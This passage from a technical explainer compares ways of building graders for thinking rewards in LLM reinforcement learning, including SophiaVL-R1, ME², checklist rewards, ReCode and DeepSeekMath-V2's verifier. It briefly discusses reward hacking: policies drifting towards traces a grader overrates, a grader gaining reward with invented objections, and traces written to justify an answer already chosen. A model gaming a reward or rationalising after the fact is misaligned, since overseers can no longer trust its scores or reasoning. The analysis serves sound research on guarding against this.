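SophiaVL-R1's criteria reverse the order, ranking A above B. Each trace is logical, correct and in one language, but the same result appears four times in B. A strict judge might give A 1.0 and B 0.8. The ME² criteria would probably favour A as well, since the steps in both are valid and a sum this simple hardly needs a second method.

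GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group of responses, so the two rubrics would push a policy in opposite directions. One would teach it to restate, check and explore, and the other to stop once it has a sound argument. Neither rubric is wrong in general. B's second method is a real check, which would be useful on problems where the model often makes mistakes. The developer has to decide how much checking the task needs before writing the rubric, and can test that decision by scoring a few pairs like this one by hand.

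### One score or several

SophiaVL-R1 uses the simplest design, a single number. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar one for questions that contain a false premise about an image. A judge model considers whether the reasoning trace is coherent, is relevant to the question, and supports the final answer. The trace then gets a single reward or penalty, so a penalty doesn't show which criterion the trace failed.

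Other graders report such qualities separately. *Filtered Reasoning Score* gives separate marks for coherence and utility, among others. Kumbhar and colleagues have the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, score the reasoning from 1 to 5 on each of six criteria:

- goal and constraint integration: the reasoning ties its decisions to the goal and the constraints
- scientific and mechanistic reasoning: suitable principles or mechanisms justify the action
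- causal logic and actionability: the reasoning about cause and effect directly supports the next step
- information density: the text gives scientific insight without unnecessary words
- scientific accuracy and consistency: the facts are right and the reasoning is coherent
- uncertainty and trade-offs: the reasoning considers alternatives, limitations or doubts

The first criterion is close to relevance, and the fifth combines accuracy with coherence. The last concerns whether the text discusses uncertainty. This differs from measuring confidence, because a model could discuss uncertainty well while being far too sure of its answers.

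Giving each of the six criteria its own mark lets a developer see which ones change during training. The total can rise because information density rises while accuracy falls, and a developer who saw only the total would miss this. Separate marks also let the developer change a criterion's weight without having the judge score everything again.

The scores still have to be combined into one reward, and a plain average lets high scores on other criteria offset a serious fault. A trace with 1 for accuracy and 5 for the other five criteria averages 4.3 out of 5. As a safeguard, ImpRIF has the judge set the whole logicality score to zero if the reasoning is entirely illogical. A similar rule for serious factual errors would be easy to add to any of these rubrics.

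Marks on different criteria may also be less independent than they look. The same model usually gives all of them, and a trace that makes a good impression may get high marks on every criterion. If two criteria nearly always receive the same mark, the second takes extra computation and gives more weight to the same quality, but adds little information. The developer can check for this by correlating the marks on a few hundred traces.

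### Fixed weights or the judge's discretion

ImpRIF sets the importance of each criterion in advance by assigning it points. Anyone can work out the deduction for a fault, as in the example above, and it is the same for every trace. The weakness is that a fixed deduction can't reflect how serious a particular fault is. A trace loses 0.2 for logicality whether a contradiction ruins its argument or appears in a passing remark.

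Zhang and colleagues let the judge model decide how to weigh the criteria. After the four comparisons, it reads both traces and the verdicts with their reasons. If the verdicts conflict with its overall reading, it must explain why and "determine which dimensions dominate the final preference". It must also name a decisive strength and a notable weakness of each trace. This lets the judge treat a fatal error differently from a minor one, but the balance between efficiency and effectiveness depends on the judge model and may change if the developer replaces it.

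Fan and colleagues also rely on the judge's discretion, with a little guidance. Their instructions define 0 as completely flawed reasoning and 1 as perfectly sound reasoning, and give 0.3 for significant flaws and 0.7 for minor errors as examples. These examples don't cover a trace that is correct but repetitive, so two judges could follow the instructions and still score trace B quite differently.

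There is little evidence on which approach trains better models. Fan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues ran ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a method) in which they changed the grader, changed its influence on the reward, or removed the thinking reward entirely. They didn't drop or reweight individual criteria, so their results can't show whether, for example, language consistency contributed anything.

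A sensible compromise is to use fixed rules for faults that should always count, such as a false claim that the answer depends on, and to leave finer comparisons to the judge. Having the judge write its reasons before its verdict, as Zhang and colleagues do, also lets a reviewer see which criterion determined the result.

### Fixed or question-specific criteria

Fixed criteria work well when the same faults recur across problems, as in mathematics. With open-ended requests, the faults depend more on the request. Liu and colleagues' checklists include an item about keeping to the exact letters given, written for a crossword-style question about a five-letter word. That item would be useless for a question about medical risks.

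GPT-4o writes the checklists before training starts, following instructions meant to keep each item about thinking rather than presentation. It has to write each item as a short phrase that names something to consider, and avoid verbs such as "write", "list" and "format". All responses to a question share the same checklist, so their scores are comparable. During training, a smaller judge model looks for concrete flaws under each item, chooses one of five levels from "very poor" to "excellent", and converts the level into a mark.

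The 13,827 training questions have 5.1 items each on average, and about three quarters have exactly five. The 70,482 items have 70,359 different wordings. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the lists are highly specific, but differently worded items can express the same idea. "Assumption validation" and "consideration of exceptions", two of their examples, would fit almost any question. When Liu and colleagues sorted 5,000 items by type, three broad types made up just over half: grounding the reasoning in the context, adapting it to the user, and planning for completeness.

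GPT-4o also writes the lists from two answers, without seeing any reasoning, so it has to guess which considerations would have led to the better answer. If people preferred that answer for its friendly tone, GPT-4o may list a quality of the reasoning instead, such as attention to the user's feelings.

Liu and colleagues tested whether question-specific checklists work better than two simpler rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B. For the generic trace score, the judge gave the whole trace one rating based on five general aspects, such as understanding the user's intent and avoiding unsupported assumptions. For the global checklist, it marked the same seven general items for every question. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers on three sets of open-ended questions. The model trained with question-specific checklists clearly beat both alternatives on all three sets.

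The comparison with the global checklist is more informative than the one with the generic score, because the global checklist keeps the full method's separate marks and changes only the items. The generic score uses general criteria and also gives a single rating, so the result can't show which difference mattered.

Even so, the result may come from the information the specific lists contain about which answer people preferred to that very question, which the global list lacks, rather than from the criteria being specific. A third checklist, written from the question alone, would separate the two explanations. The experiment also used one model and 480 test questions. On those questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the full method's lead over training without a thinking reward ran from 1.9 to 17.5 percentage points, so small differences between checklist designs would be hard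 to detect.

*RiT* (short for "Rubrics-in-Thinking"; Tian and colleagues, 2026) also uses rubrics in reinforcement learning for reasoning. Liu and colleagues cite it as related work and describe their own contribution as deriving the lists of criteria from preference pairs and applying them to traces during training.

ImpRIF makes grading specific in another way. It uses the same criteria for every instruction, but gives the judge a reference chain that shows which conditions the trace should have worked out. This needs a reliable reference, which Yang and colleagues have because they generate the instructions themselves. For a developer who already has worked solutions, this is probably easier than writing thousands of checklists, but the checklist method makes better use of data that contains only preferences between answers.

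### Written reasons and real causes

All these rubrics score what a trace contains, not whether the reasoning caused the answer. If a model settles on 45 at once and then writes trace A to justify it, the trace gets the same score as it would if the model had needed every line to reach 45.

Some criteria are close to testing whether the reasoning caused the model's output, but don't test it. Li and colleagues' judge checks whether the reasoning supports the final answer, but an argument can support an answer that the model reached in another way. Kumbhar and colleagues want traces that are causally useful for the research steps that follow, so they add a reward that is high when both the trace and the steps score well. But a good trace followed by a good step earns this reward even if the model would have written the same step without the trace.

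One of Liu and colleagues' case studies has the same limitation. When asked about the main challenges in education, the model trained with checklists first plans to find categories, give examples, consider who is affected and cover the most important issues. Its answer is fuller than that of the model trained without checklists, and Liu and colleagues write that the answer reflects the plan. But training could have taught the model to write longer plans and, separately, fuller answers. To find out, a researcher would have to change or remove the plan and see whether the answer changes.

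## Collecting labelled traces and training the grader

Once the criteria exist, a model has to apply them to the traces the policy generates. Zhang and colleagues trained their policies for 300 steps, with 512 questions per step and 8 responses per question, so one run produced about 1.2 million traces. Scoring that many traces with a large judge model is slow and expensive. The usual solution is to have the judge label a sample once, before policy training starts, and then train a much smaller model to reproduce its labels.

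The developer has to decide whose traces to label, and whether to score each trace or pick the better of two. SophiaVL-R1 labels the policy's own traces with scores, while the ME² grader is trained on pairwise comparisons of traces from other models.

### Scoring the policy's own traces

For SophiaVL-R1, Fan and colleagues first gathered about 130,000 questions from public datasets, some with images and some with text only. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on these questions with GRPO and saved 470,331 of its responses. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct then gave each response a score from 0 to 1 based on the five criteria.

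Fan and colleagues removed noisy samples with hand-written rules. They then sampled from the rest so that each of ten score bands held between 5,000 and 15,000 examples. This left 156,703 examples, a third of the original number. (The range must be approximate, because ten bands of 15,000 would hold only 150,000.)

The last step is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. The smallest model of the family, with 3 billion parameters, learns to write the score when given a question and a trace. Fan and colleagues trained it for two passes over the data on four GPUs.

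Using the policy's own traces matters because a grader is most reliable on text that resembles its training data. The saved responses contain the mistakes this model makes, such as confusing a length with an angle. Because they come from a training run, they also show how the model writes while it is learning. Collecting them requires no extra training run if the developer already planned to run GRPO without a thinking reward as a baseline.

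The match is still imperfect. The grader didn't exist during the first run, so the policy wasn't trained against it. In the second run it is, and the policy may drift towards traces that the grader overrates. The grader's training data can't contain many of these. A developer could retrain the grader with traces from the second run as well, but those would also need to be labelled.

The balanced distribution matters because a grader could otherwise do well by always giving the most common score. If the judge gave 700 out of 1,000 traces a score of 0.8, a grader that always wrote 0.8 would be right 70 percent of the time. It would be useless in GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group. If each of ten bands holds a tenth of the examples, always giving the same score works only 10 percent of the time, so the grader has to learn what distinguishes the traces.

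A drawback of balancing is that it gives more weight to the judge's mistakes in rare bands. Suppose that 1 trace in 100 deserves a score of 0.1, and that the judge scores all of these correctly but also gives 0.1 to 1 in 100 of the others. The judge is right about 99 percent of the time, but about half of the labels in the 0.1 band are wrong. Balanced sampling gives this band as much weight as the others, so filtering out noise matters most there.

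Another weakness of fine-tuning on scores as text is that the standard method rewards only the exact digits. If the label is 0.7, an answer of 0.6 counts as just as wrong as 0.1. The grader can still learn that 0.6 and 0.7 are close, because similar traces get both labels.

### Choosing between two traces

A judge that gives absolute scores needs a stable scale, so that a 0.6 on one question means the same as a 0.6 on another. Zhang and colleagues, who presented the ME² grader at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, avoid needing such a scale by having the judge only pick the better of two traces. They argue that these comparisons are more reliable than scores and easier to collect in large numbers.

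They took 64,000 questions from WebInstruct-verified, a collection of science and mathematics questions with checkable answers. Seven open models answered each question four times:

- three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters
- two Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 8 and 70 billion
- two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion

This makes 28 traces per question and almost 1.8 million in total. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, checked the final answers, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the traces whose answers were correct. About 180,000 traces went through the rest of the process.

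None of the seven models is among the three policies that Zhang and colleagues later trained, so their grader has to score traces from models it wasn't trained on. But they could use one grader for all three policies, while a grader trained on one model's mistakes may not transfer to another.

Mixing models is risky because each family has its own style. GPT-OSS often opens a step with "need", as in "Need to compute", while the other two families use "therefore" more. If the judge usually preferred one family, the grader could do well on the training data by recognising these words. Comparing only traces from the same model would prevent this, but the traces in each pair would then differ less in quality.

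### Turning a trace into a graph

Before making any comparisons, Zhang and colleagues split each trace into steps and arrange them in a directed acyclic graph. This is a diagram with arrows from each step to the later steps that build on it, and the arrows never form a loop. If a model returns to an earlier idea, the graph shows a new branch from that point.

The algorithm takes the steps in order. For each new step, the judge chooses one of three actions:

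- continue: the step follows from the one just before it
- backtrack: the step restarts from, or rechecks, an earlier point on the current path
- merge: the step combines results from different branches

Consider an invented problem. A rectangle is 3 longer than it is wide and has an area of 40, and the task is to find its perimeter. The trace has six steps:

1. Let the width be w, so w(w + 3) = 40.
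2. Complete the square: (w + 1.5)² = 42.25.
3. Now I need the square root of 42.25, which looks messy.
4. Alternatively, look for two factors of 40 that differ by 3. These are 5 and 8.
5. So the width is 5 and the length is 8.
6. The perimeter is 2 × (5 + 8) = 26.

Step 1 is the root of the graph. The judge then places the other five steps:

| New step | Possible parents | Action | Parent chosen |
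|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Continue | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | Continue | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | Backtrack | 1 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4 | Continue | 4 |
| 6 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Continue | 5 |

The possible parents are the steps on the current path, from the root to the latest step, and the last step of each other branch. After the model gives up on completing the square, step 2 is no longer on the current path, so it is removed from the list. Step 3 stays because it ends the abandoned branch, and the model might return to it. Shortening the list keeps the judge's prompt short in a long trace, though it makes little difference with six steps. Zhang and colleagues add that a judge chooses parents less accurately from a very long list.

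A program then joins each unbranched run of steps into a block. For this trace, the summaries and tags that the judge reads for the two macro criteria would look roughly like this:

| Block | Steps | Place in the graph | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Root, leads to B and C | Sets up an equation for the width |
| B | 2, 3 | Follows A, leads nowhere | Completes the square and stops at the root |
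| C | 4, 5, 6 | Follows A, leads nowhere | Finds the sides by factoring and gets a perimeter of 26 |

To extract the main path for the two micro criteria, the program takes the block with the final answer and every block it builds on. Here the main path is blocks A and C (steps 1, 4, 5 and 6).

If the model had instead found that the square root is 6.5 and ended by noting that both methods give a width of 5, the last step would be a merge, and the main path would include both branches. Zhang and colleagues report that merges are rare and that most traces are long runs with an occasional branch.

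The graph can be wrong. The judge is instructed to choose "continue" if in doubt. If it did so for step 4, all six steps would form one chain and therefore one block. The summary would no longer show the dead end, and steps 2 and 3 would appear on the main path, where the judge might penalize them as wasted steps. Zhang and colleagues expect comparisons to be less sensitive to such errors than scores. They also repeat each comparison several times, but this doesn't help if every repeat uses the same wrong graph.

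### From verdicts to training pairs

Language models often favour a text because it comes first or second, so the judge compares each pair of traces three times in each order. Zhang and colleagues keep a pair only if the verdicts agree and are not ties. This removes pairs where the judge always picks the first trace, because its verdict changes when the order does.

The dataset includes at most four pairs per question. About 130,000 comparisons produced 103,000 training pairs and 1,500 validation pairs, so about one in five comparisons gave no usable label.

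This removes a lot of noise, but it also removes close comparisons, which may be common in reinforcement learning. There, the grader has to rank the eight responses in a GRPO group, which all come from the same policy at the same point in training. These responses may resemble each other much more than a trace from a 1.7-billion-parameter model resembles one from a 120-billion-parameter model.

Building the graphs was the most expensive part. Each trace took about 30 calls to the judge at about 1,000 tokens per call, or 5.4 billion tokens for 180,000 traces. The comparisons took another 3.6 billion. All the steps together used less than 12 billion tokens and cost about $5,000, or 5 cents per training pair.

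The true cost is probably somewhat higher, because the estimate assumes four runs per comparison, although the described procedure uses six, and leaves out the computing time for generating the traces. But even at 10 cents per pair, a person paid $30 an hour would have to compare two long traces in 12 seconds to cost the same.

### Learning a score from preferences

The grader is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues replace its next-word prediction layer with one that outputs a single number. This grader gets only the raw trace, so it has to learn to recognise good structure from the text.

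The training pairs contain no scores, only preferences. To learn scores from them, Zhang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for paired comparisons. If the grader gives traces a and b of question x the scores r(x, a) and r(x, b), the model assumes that the probability of a judge preferring a is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

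The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the grader's scores give to the judge's actual choice. With w for the trace the judge preferred and l for the other one, this is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,w) - r(x,l)\big)$$

Suppose the grader gives the preferred trace 1.2 and the other one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 and the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. The table adds three other cases:

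| Score of the preferred trace | Score of the other trace | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Training lowers the loss by moving the two scores apart in the right direction. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference is 1 minus the probability the grader gives to the correct ranking. It is 0.27 if the grader ranks the pair correctly by one point, and 0.73 if it ranks the pair wrongly by one point. The grader therefore learns most from pairs it ranks wrongly, and hardly anything from a pair it already ranks correctly by three points.

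The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2, so Zhang and colleagues add a small penalty that keeps the average score near zero. Both traces in a pair also answer the same question, so training does not make scores comparable between questions. This is harmless in GRPO and best-of-N selection, which compare responses to one question. It would be a problem if a developer wanted to discard every trace below a fixed score.

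A large difference in score also doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in quality. The judge's labels record which trace is better but not by how much, so the difference in score reflects how predictable the judge's choice is. If the judge nearly always picks the less wordy trace, wordiness may lower the score by several points, while a serious logical error that the judge often misses may lower it by much less.

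Zhang and colleagues trained the grader for one pass over the pairs, which took about 540 updates and 20 hours. The training loss ended at around 0.30, about what it would be if the grader always scored the preferred trace one point higher than the other.

### Training on correct answers only

Zhang and colleagues left out traces with wrong answers partly to keep the grader from repeating the verifier's work, and partly because wrong answers made the judge less consistent in early tests. One trace might reason well but get the answer wrong through a small slip, while another reaches the right answer by an illogical shortcut. The judge then has to weigh good reasoning against a correct answer, and its verdict can go either way. If both answers are correct, it can focus on the reasoning.

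The filter doesn't remove all bad reasoning. Ding and colleagues found that correct responses often contain invalid steps, so the traces given to the grader still include such steps, but only ones that didn't lead to a wrong answer.

Each trace could have at most 8,192 tokens. A model that repeats itself until it reaches this limit never gives an answer, so the worst cases of repetition never reach the judge. A pair needs two correct traces, so difficult questions also supply fewer pairs, and the grader gets the least training on the problems where a policy most needs guidance.

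How much this matters depends on how the grader is used. Zhang and colleagues give wrong answers no reward during reinforcement learning, so the grader's scores for failed traces have no effect. In best-of-N selection there may be no answer key, so the grader has to rank failed traces too. It did this better than its training would suggest, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 44.7 to 64.0 percent by choosing from 16 traces. It could still give a high score to a concise, orderly trace that is wrong, since it was never trained to score one low.

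Fan and colleagues made the opposite choice for SophiaVL-R1 and kept responses with wrong answers. Their grader was therefore trained on failed reasoning, but its score is more likely to reflect whether the answer is correct, which the verifier already measures. The judge had instructions to ignore correctness, but many of the traces state the answer in their last line, and a fault is easier to notice if it leads to an absurd result. Filtering out wrong answers makes sense if a developer gives the thinking reward only to correct responses, but if wrong ones can receive it too, the grader's training data needs to include some.

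### Creating better and worse traces on purpose

A developer can also create flawed traces deliberately. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the SophiaVL-R1 team) does this for programming problems. A model with 32 billion parameters writes a trace for each problem, then edits it to produce a better version and a worse one. To improve the trace, the model might remove a redundant step or make a transition clearer. To make it worse, the model inserts a subtle flaw, such as a false statement or a gap in the logic. The edits concern factual accuracy, logical rigour and coherence.

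This gives three kinds of pairs: improved over original, original over worse, and improved over worse. ReCode trained graders with 3 and 7 billion parameters on these pairs, also using the Bradley-Terry loss.

No judge has to compare the traces, because the label follows from the editing instruction. The developer can also decide which faults the grader sees and how often. But a label is wrong if the editor fails to improve a trace when asked to, or accidentally repairs one when asked to add errors. Inserted errors may also differ from those a policy makes. The edited text could have a recognisable style, and the grader might learn to detect that style instead of judging the reasoning.

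Fan, Zhang and colleagues also provide a direct comparison between preferences and scores. They trained the same base models once on pairs and once on scores, then tested how often each grader picked the better of two responses. The table gives the results in percent:

| Grader | Reasoning about code | General benchmark, code | General benchmark, mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, scores | 51.0 | 49.4 | 47.2 | 49.2 |
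| 3 billion, pairs | 57.9 | 63.6 | 93.5 | 71.7 |
| 7 billion, scores | 57.7 | 80.2 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| 7 billion, pairs | 62.6 | 88.6 | 99.8 | 83.7 |

Training on pairs gave better results in every column, but the large differences in the averages come mostly from mathematics. The first column is the most relevant to thinking rewards, because the ReCode team built that test to compare reasoning. On that test, training on pairs improved the 7-billion-parameter grader's score by only 4.9 points, or about 11 of the 219 test pairs. Neither version did very well, since guessing would score 50 percent.

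### A grader that has to justify its score

The graders described so far return a number without an explanation. DeepSeek trained a grader that writes a criticism before giving a score (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). It grades finished mathematical proofs rather than the private reasoning that precedes them, so it is not a thinking reward model, but its training method could be useful for one.

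Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems that require proofs, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a language model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a random sample. A proof got 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had small errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw.

The grader learns by reinforcement learning. It reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the grader's reward is

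$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

The first factor of the reward is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. If the expert scored a proof 0, a grader that gives it 0.5 receives a reward of 0.5, and one that gives it 1 receives no reward. Unlike fine-tuning on scores as text, this method gives partial reward for a score close to the expert's. It also needs no example critiques, because the grader learns from its own attempts.

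The grader's reward depends only on the score it gives. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it skips a case. If the grader overlooks the missing case, objects to a correct inequality, and also gives 0.5, it earns the full reward because the scores match.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the grader's criticisms. Mathematicians rated some of the grader's reports, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. It gives a report 0 if every fault in it is imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. If all the faults are real, the report gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't fit the faults. The team then multiplied the grader's reward by this rating, so the invented objection to the inequality would get no reward.

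The meta-verifier checks only the faults that the grader reports. If the grader rates a bad proof as perfect, the meta-verifier accepts the report, even if the errors are obvious. The other part of the reward penalizes this mistake, because the grader's score is then too high. This division makes the meta-verifier's task easier, since checking whether a particular objection is valid is simpler than searching a whole proof for errors.

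With the meta-verifier, the average quality of the grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But this quality was measured by the same meta-verifier that the grader had been trained to get high ratings from, so the real improvement may be smaller.

DeepSeek later used the two models to replace the mathematicians. The grader writes several reports on each new proof, and the meta-verifier runs several checks on each report that claims a fault. The proof gets the lowest score in any report, provided enough of the reports with that score pass the checks. If no report contains a valid fault, the proof gets a score of 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

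This process supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. It also let DeepSeek retrain the grader on new proofs as the proof-writing model improved. The SophiaVL-R1 and ME² graders stay fixed while the policy trains.

A developer adapting this to reasoning traces would have to change the rubric, because one that requires flawless steps would penalize every abandoned attempt. The meta-verifier would be useful for errors of fact or calculation, which are either present or not. It would help less with economy, because two reasonable models could reach different conclusions about whether a second check was unnecessary.

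### Using a judge without training a grader

Some developers skip training a grader and prompt a judge model during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues do this for the Thinking Checklist Reward, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge. Each training step uses 128 questions with 8 responses each, so the judge may have to process 1,024 traces before the next step.

Kumbhar et al. and Yang et al. also use prompted judges. Yang et al.'s judge uses a reference chain of reasoning, while the SophiaVL-R1 and ME² graders work without one.

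A prompted judge needs no labelled traces. The developer can change a criterion by editing a sentence in the prompt, whereas a trained grader would need new labels and another round of training. The developer can also easily replace the judge when a better model appears.

However, the judge has to grade well enough for its reward to help. Fan and colleagues tested this by replacing their trained 3-billion-parameter grader with the same model before fine-tuning. With the untrained grader, the policy did slightly better than GRPO without any thinking reward on five of seven benchmarks and worse on the other two. The trained grader gave better results than the untrained one on all seven. This shows that a small model needs training before it can grade well. Fan and colleagues didn't try using the 72-billion-parameter judge directly as the reward, so their results don't show whether a small trained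 grader is better than a large prompted judge.

Cost limits how careful a prompted judge can be. If Zhang and colleagues had built a graph for each of the 1.2 million traces in one training run, they would have needed about 37 billion tokens, three times as many as for their entire dataset. At the same price, the graphs would cost about $15,000 per run, not counting any comparisons. The run would also be slow, because the judge can't place a step until it has placed the earlier ones. Their trained grader increased the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter policy only from 176 to 196 GPU-hours.

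A prompted judge is therefore a good choice while the criteria are still changing, or if one call per trace is enough. Training a grader is worthwhile once the criteria are settled and the developer plans several runs, especially if a good label takes many calls.

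## Checking the grader before using it

A trained grader returns a number for any trace, including traces it can't judge. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever raises that number, so a developer should look for the grader's weaknesses before it begins. The natural order is to check the labels, then whether the grader learned them, and then how it handles text and tasks outside its training data.

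### Whether people agree with the labels

One judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced all the labels for the ME² grader, so the grader might have learned that model's preferences instead of reasoning quality. To test this, Zhang and colleagues drew 400 labelled pairs and asked three human experts and three other language models to pick the better trace in each or declare a tie.

| Reviewer | Agreement with the labels, ties excluded |
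|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0% |
| Human experts | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.3% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The three models come from companies other than DeepSeek, so a bias unique to DeepSeek-V3.2 can't explain much of the agreement. Language models may still share some biases, so the experts' figure is the most important.

Leaving out ties raises all four figures. Suppose the experts had called 100 of the 400 pairs ties and agreed with the label on 270 of the other 300. Their agreement would be 90 percent, but they would have confirmed only 67.5 percent of the labels. Zhang and colleagues give no tie counts for this check, so the share of labels the experts confirmed is unknown.

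The 400 pairs were also fairly easy, because the dataset excludes pairs on which the judge's verdicts varied. The check therefore shows that the labels are mostly right where the difference is clear, but it doesn't show that anyone could reliably rank the more similar responses in a GRPO group.

### Whether the grader learned them

Zhang and colleagues kept 1,497 labelled pairs out of training and tested four graders on them. The prompted judge is again DeepSeek-V3.2, with the same instructions but plain traces instead of the graph-based versions.

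| Grader | Right | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy, ties counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ME² grader | 1,326 | 0 | 171 | 88.6% |
| Prompted judge | 1,176 | 232 | 89 | 78.6% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 935 | 0 | 562 | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 693 | 0 | 804 | 46.3% |

The trained grader's lead over the prompted judge depends on how ties are counted. A grader that outputs a precise number almost never ties, while a judge that may answer "tie" gets no credit each time it does. Excluding ties, the prompted judge is right 93 percent of the time. If each tie were settled by a coin flip, the judge would be right about 86 percent of the time, only two percentage points below the trained grader.

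The 93 percent shows that DeepSeek-V3.2 usually agrees with itself when it is given the traces in a different form. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels are reliable, but it is weak evidence because the same model produced the labels.

The trained grader has a similar advantage. The test labels come from the same pipeline as its training labels, so a high score shows that it can reproduce the pipeline's verdicts. It would score just as well if it had also learned the pipeline's mistakes. If about one label in ten is wrong, as the experts' answers suggest, a perfect judge of reasoning would score only about 90 percent on this test, and a grader that scored 97 percent would probably be copying the pipeline's errors.

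The test put the two process reward models (PRMs) at a disadvantage because they were built for another purpose. Both learned partly from whether steps or answers were correct, but every trace in the test reaches the correct answer. ReasonFlux-PRM also rates mostly the quality of single steps, while the labels depend partly on overall structure. Its result of 62.5 percent shows that the two ideas of quality overlap somewhat, and doesn't mean it is a bad PRM.

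Zhang and colleagues describe the 46.3 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as close to random. A rough 95 percent margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,497 pairs, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the result is slightly but clearly below 50. This PRM weakly prefers the traces that the judge rejected. Using it as a thinking reward would have pushed the policy slightly in the wrong direction, at least by the ME² standard.

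Two additions would make a held-out test more informative. The first is a simple baseline, such as a rule that always picks the shorter trace. Two of the four ME² criteria concern efficiency, so this rule might do quite well, and the grader is useful only to the extent that it beats the rule. The second is a separate accuracy figure for pairs in which the same model wrote both traces. If accuracy were 89 percent overall but 65 percent on those pairs, the grader would have learned mainly to recognise which model wrote each trace.

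The developer should also keep all pairs from the same question together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the test could include questions, or even traces, that the grader was trained on.

### How the grader does on other people's tests

Fan and colleagues tested the SophiaVL-R1 grader on *VL-RewardBench*, an independent benchmark by Li, Wei and colleagues (2024). It has 1,250 questions about images, each with a better and a worse response. A grader has to pick the better one, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

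The table shows accuracy in percent, with the number of pairs of each kind. The last row comes from Li and colleagues' own tests.

| Grader | General (183) | Hallucination (749) | Reasoning (318) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SophiaVL-R1 grader (3 billion) | 45.4 | 46.8 | 54.4 | 48.6 |
| Same model before training | 34.4 | 42.1 | 51.5 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 34.5 | 58.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 39.5 |
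| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 |

The small grader built by Fan and colleagues has an overall score within the margin of error of guessing. They correctly point out that it beats much larger models overall and is particularly good at detecting hallucinations (descriptions of things that aren't in the image), but those larger models score worse than guessing.

Many scores are below 50 because of how Li and colleagues chose the pairs. For the general and hallucination questions, they kept only pairs that four small models had all misjudged, then had people check the labels. A score below 50 on these pairs means a grader tends to make the same mistakes as the small models. On randomly chosen pairs of the same kinds, Google's Gemini models scored above 95 percent, so the low scores don't mean these graders are usually wrong. Training did make the SophiaVL-R1 grader less prone to the small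 models' mistakes.

Li and colleagues didn't filter the reasoning pairs this way, and these are the pairs most like what the grader is meant to judge. On these pairs, the grader scored 54.4 percent, below GPT-4o-mini's 58.2. The margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the grader's score is consistent with guessing. Training added 2.9 points, or about nine pairs.

The test still isn't a perfect match for a thinking reward. If only one response in a reasoning pair had the right answer, it counted as better. The annotators compared the reasoning only when both answers were right. This puts a grader told to ignore the answer at a disadvantage. GPT-4o may have an advantage, since it wrote some of the responses and drafted the labels that people then checked.

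Li and colleagues also tested whether a grader's score on their benchmark predicts how useful it is in practice. Six graders each chose among eight responses to questions from MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge with images. Graders with higher benchmark scores produced larger gains in accuracy, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.91 for the two models that wrote the responses. Six graders is a small sample, and choosing among finished responses is easier than guiding training, but a benchmark score near 50 percent is still a reason to examine a grader more closely.

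Individual scores can show what is going wrong. Some of the examples that Fan and colleagues print are clear misjudgements:

- The flawed trace about stacked triangles got 0.7 and a sound one got 0.9, so the order was right but the gap was small.
- In a problem about splitting a restaurant bill, a response with an obvious arithmetic error and a wrong answer also got 0.7, more than one of the correct responses. By their figures, the wrong responses in that group scored about 0.3 higher on average than the correct ones.
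- In an open-ended task, a response that identified six key points got 0.8 and one that identified eight got 0.0, the score for completely flawed reasoning.

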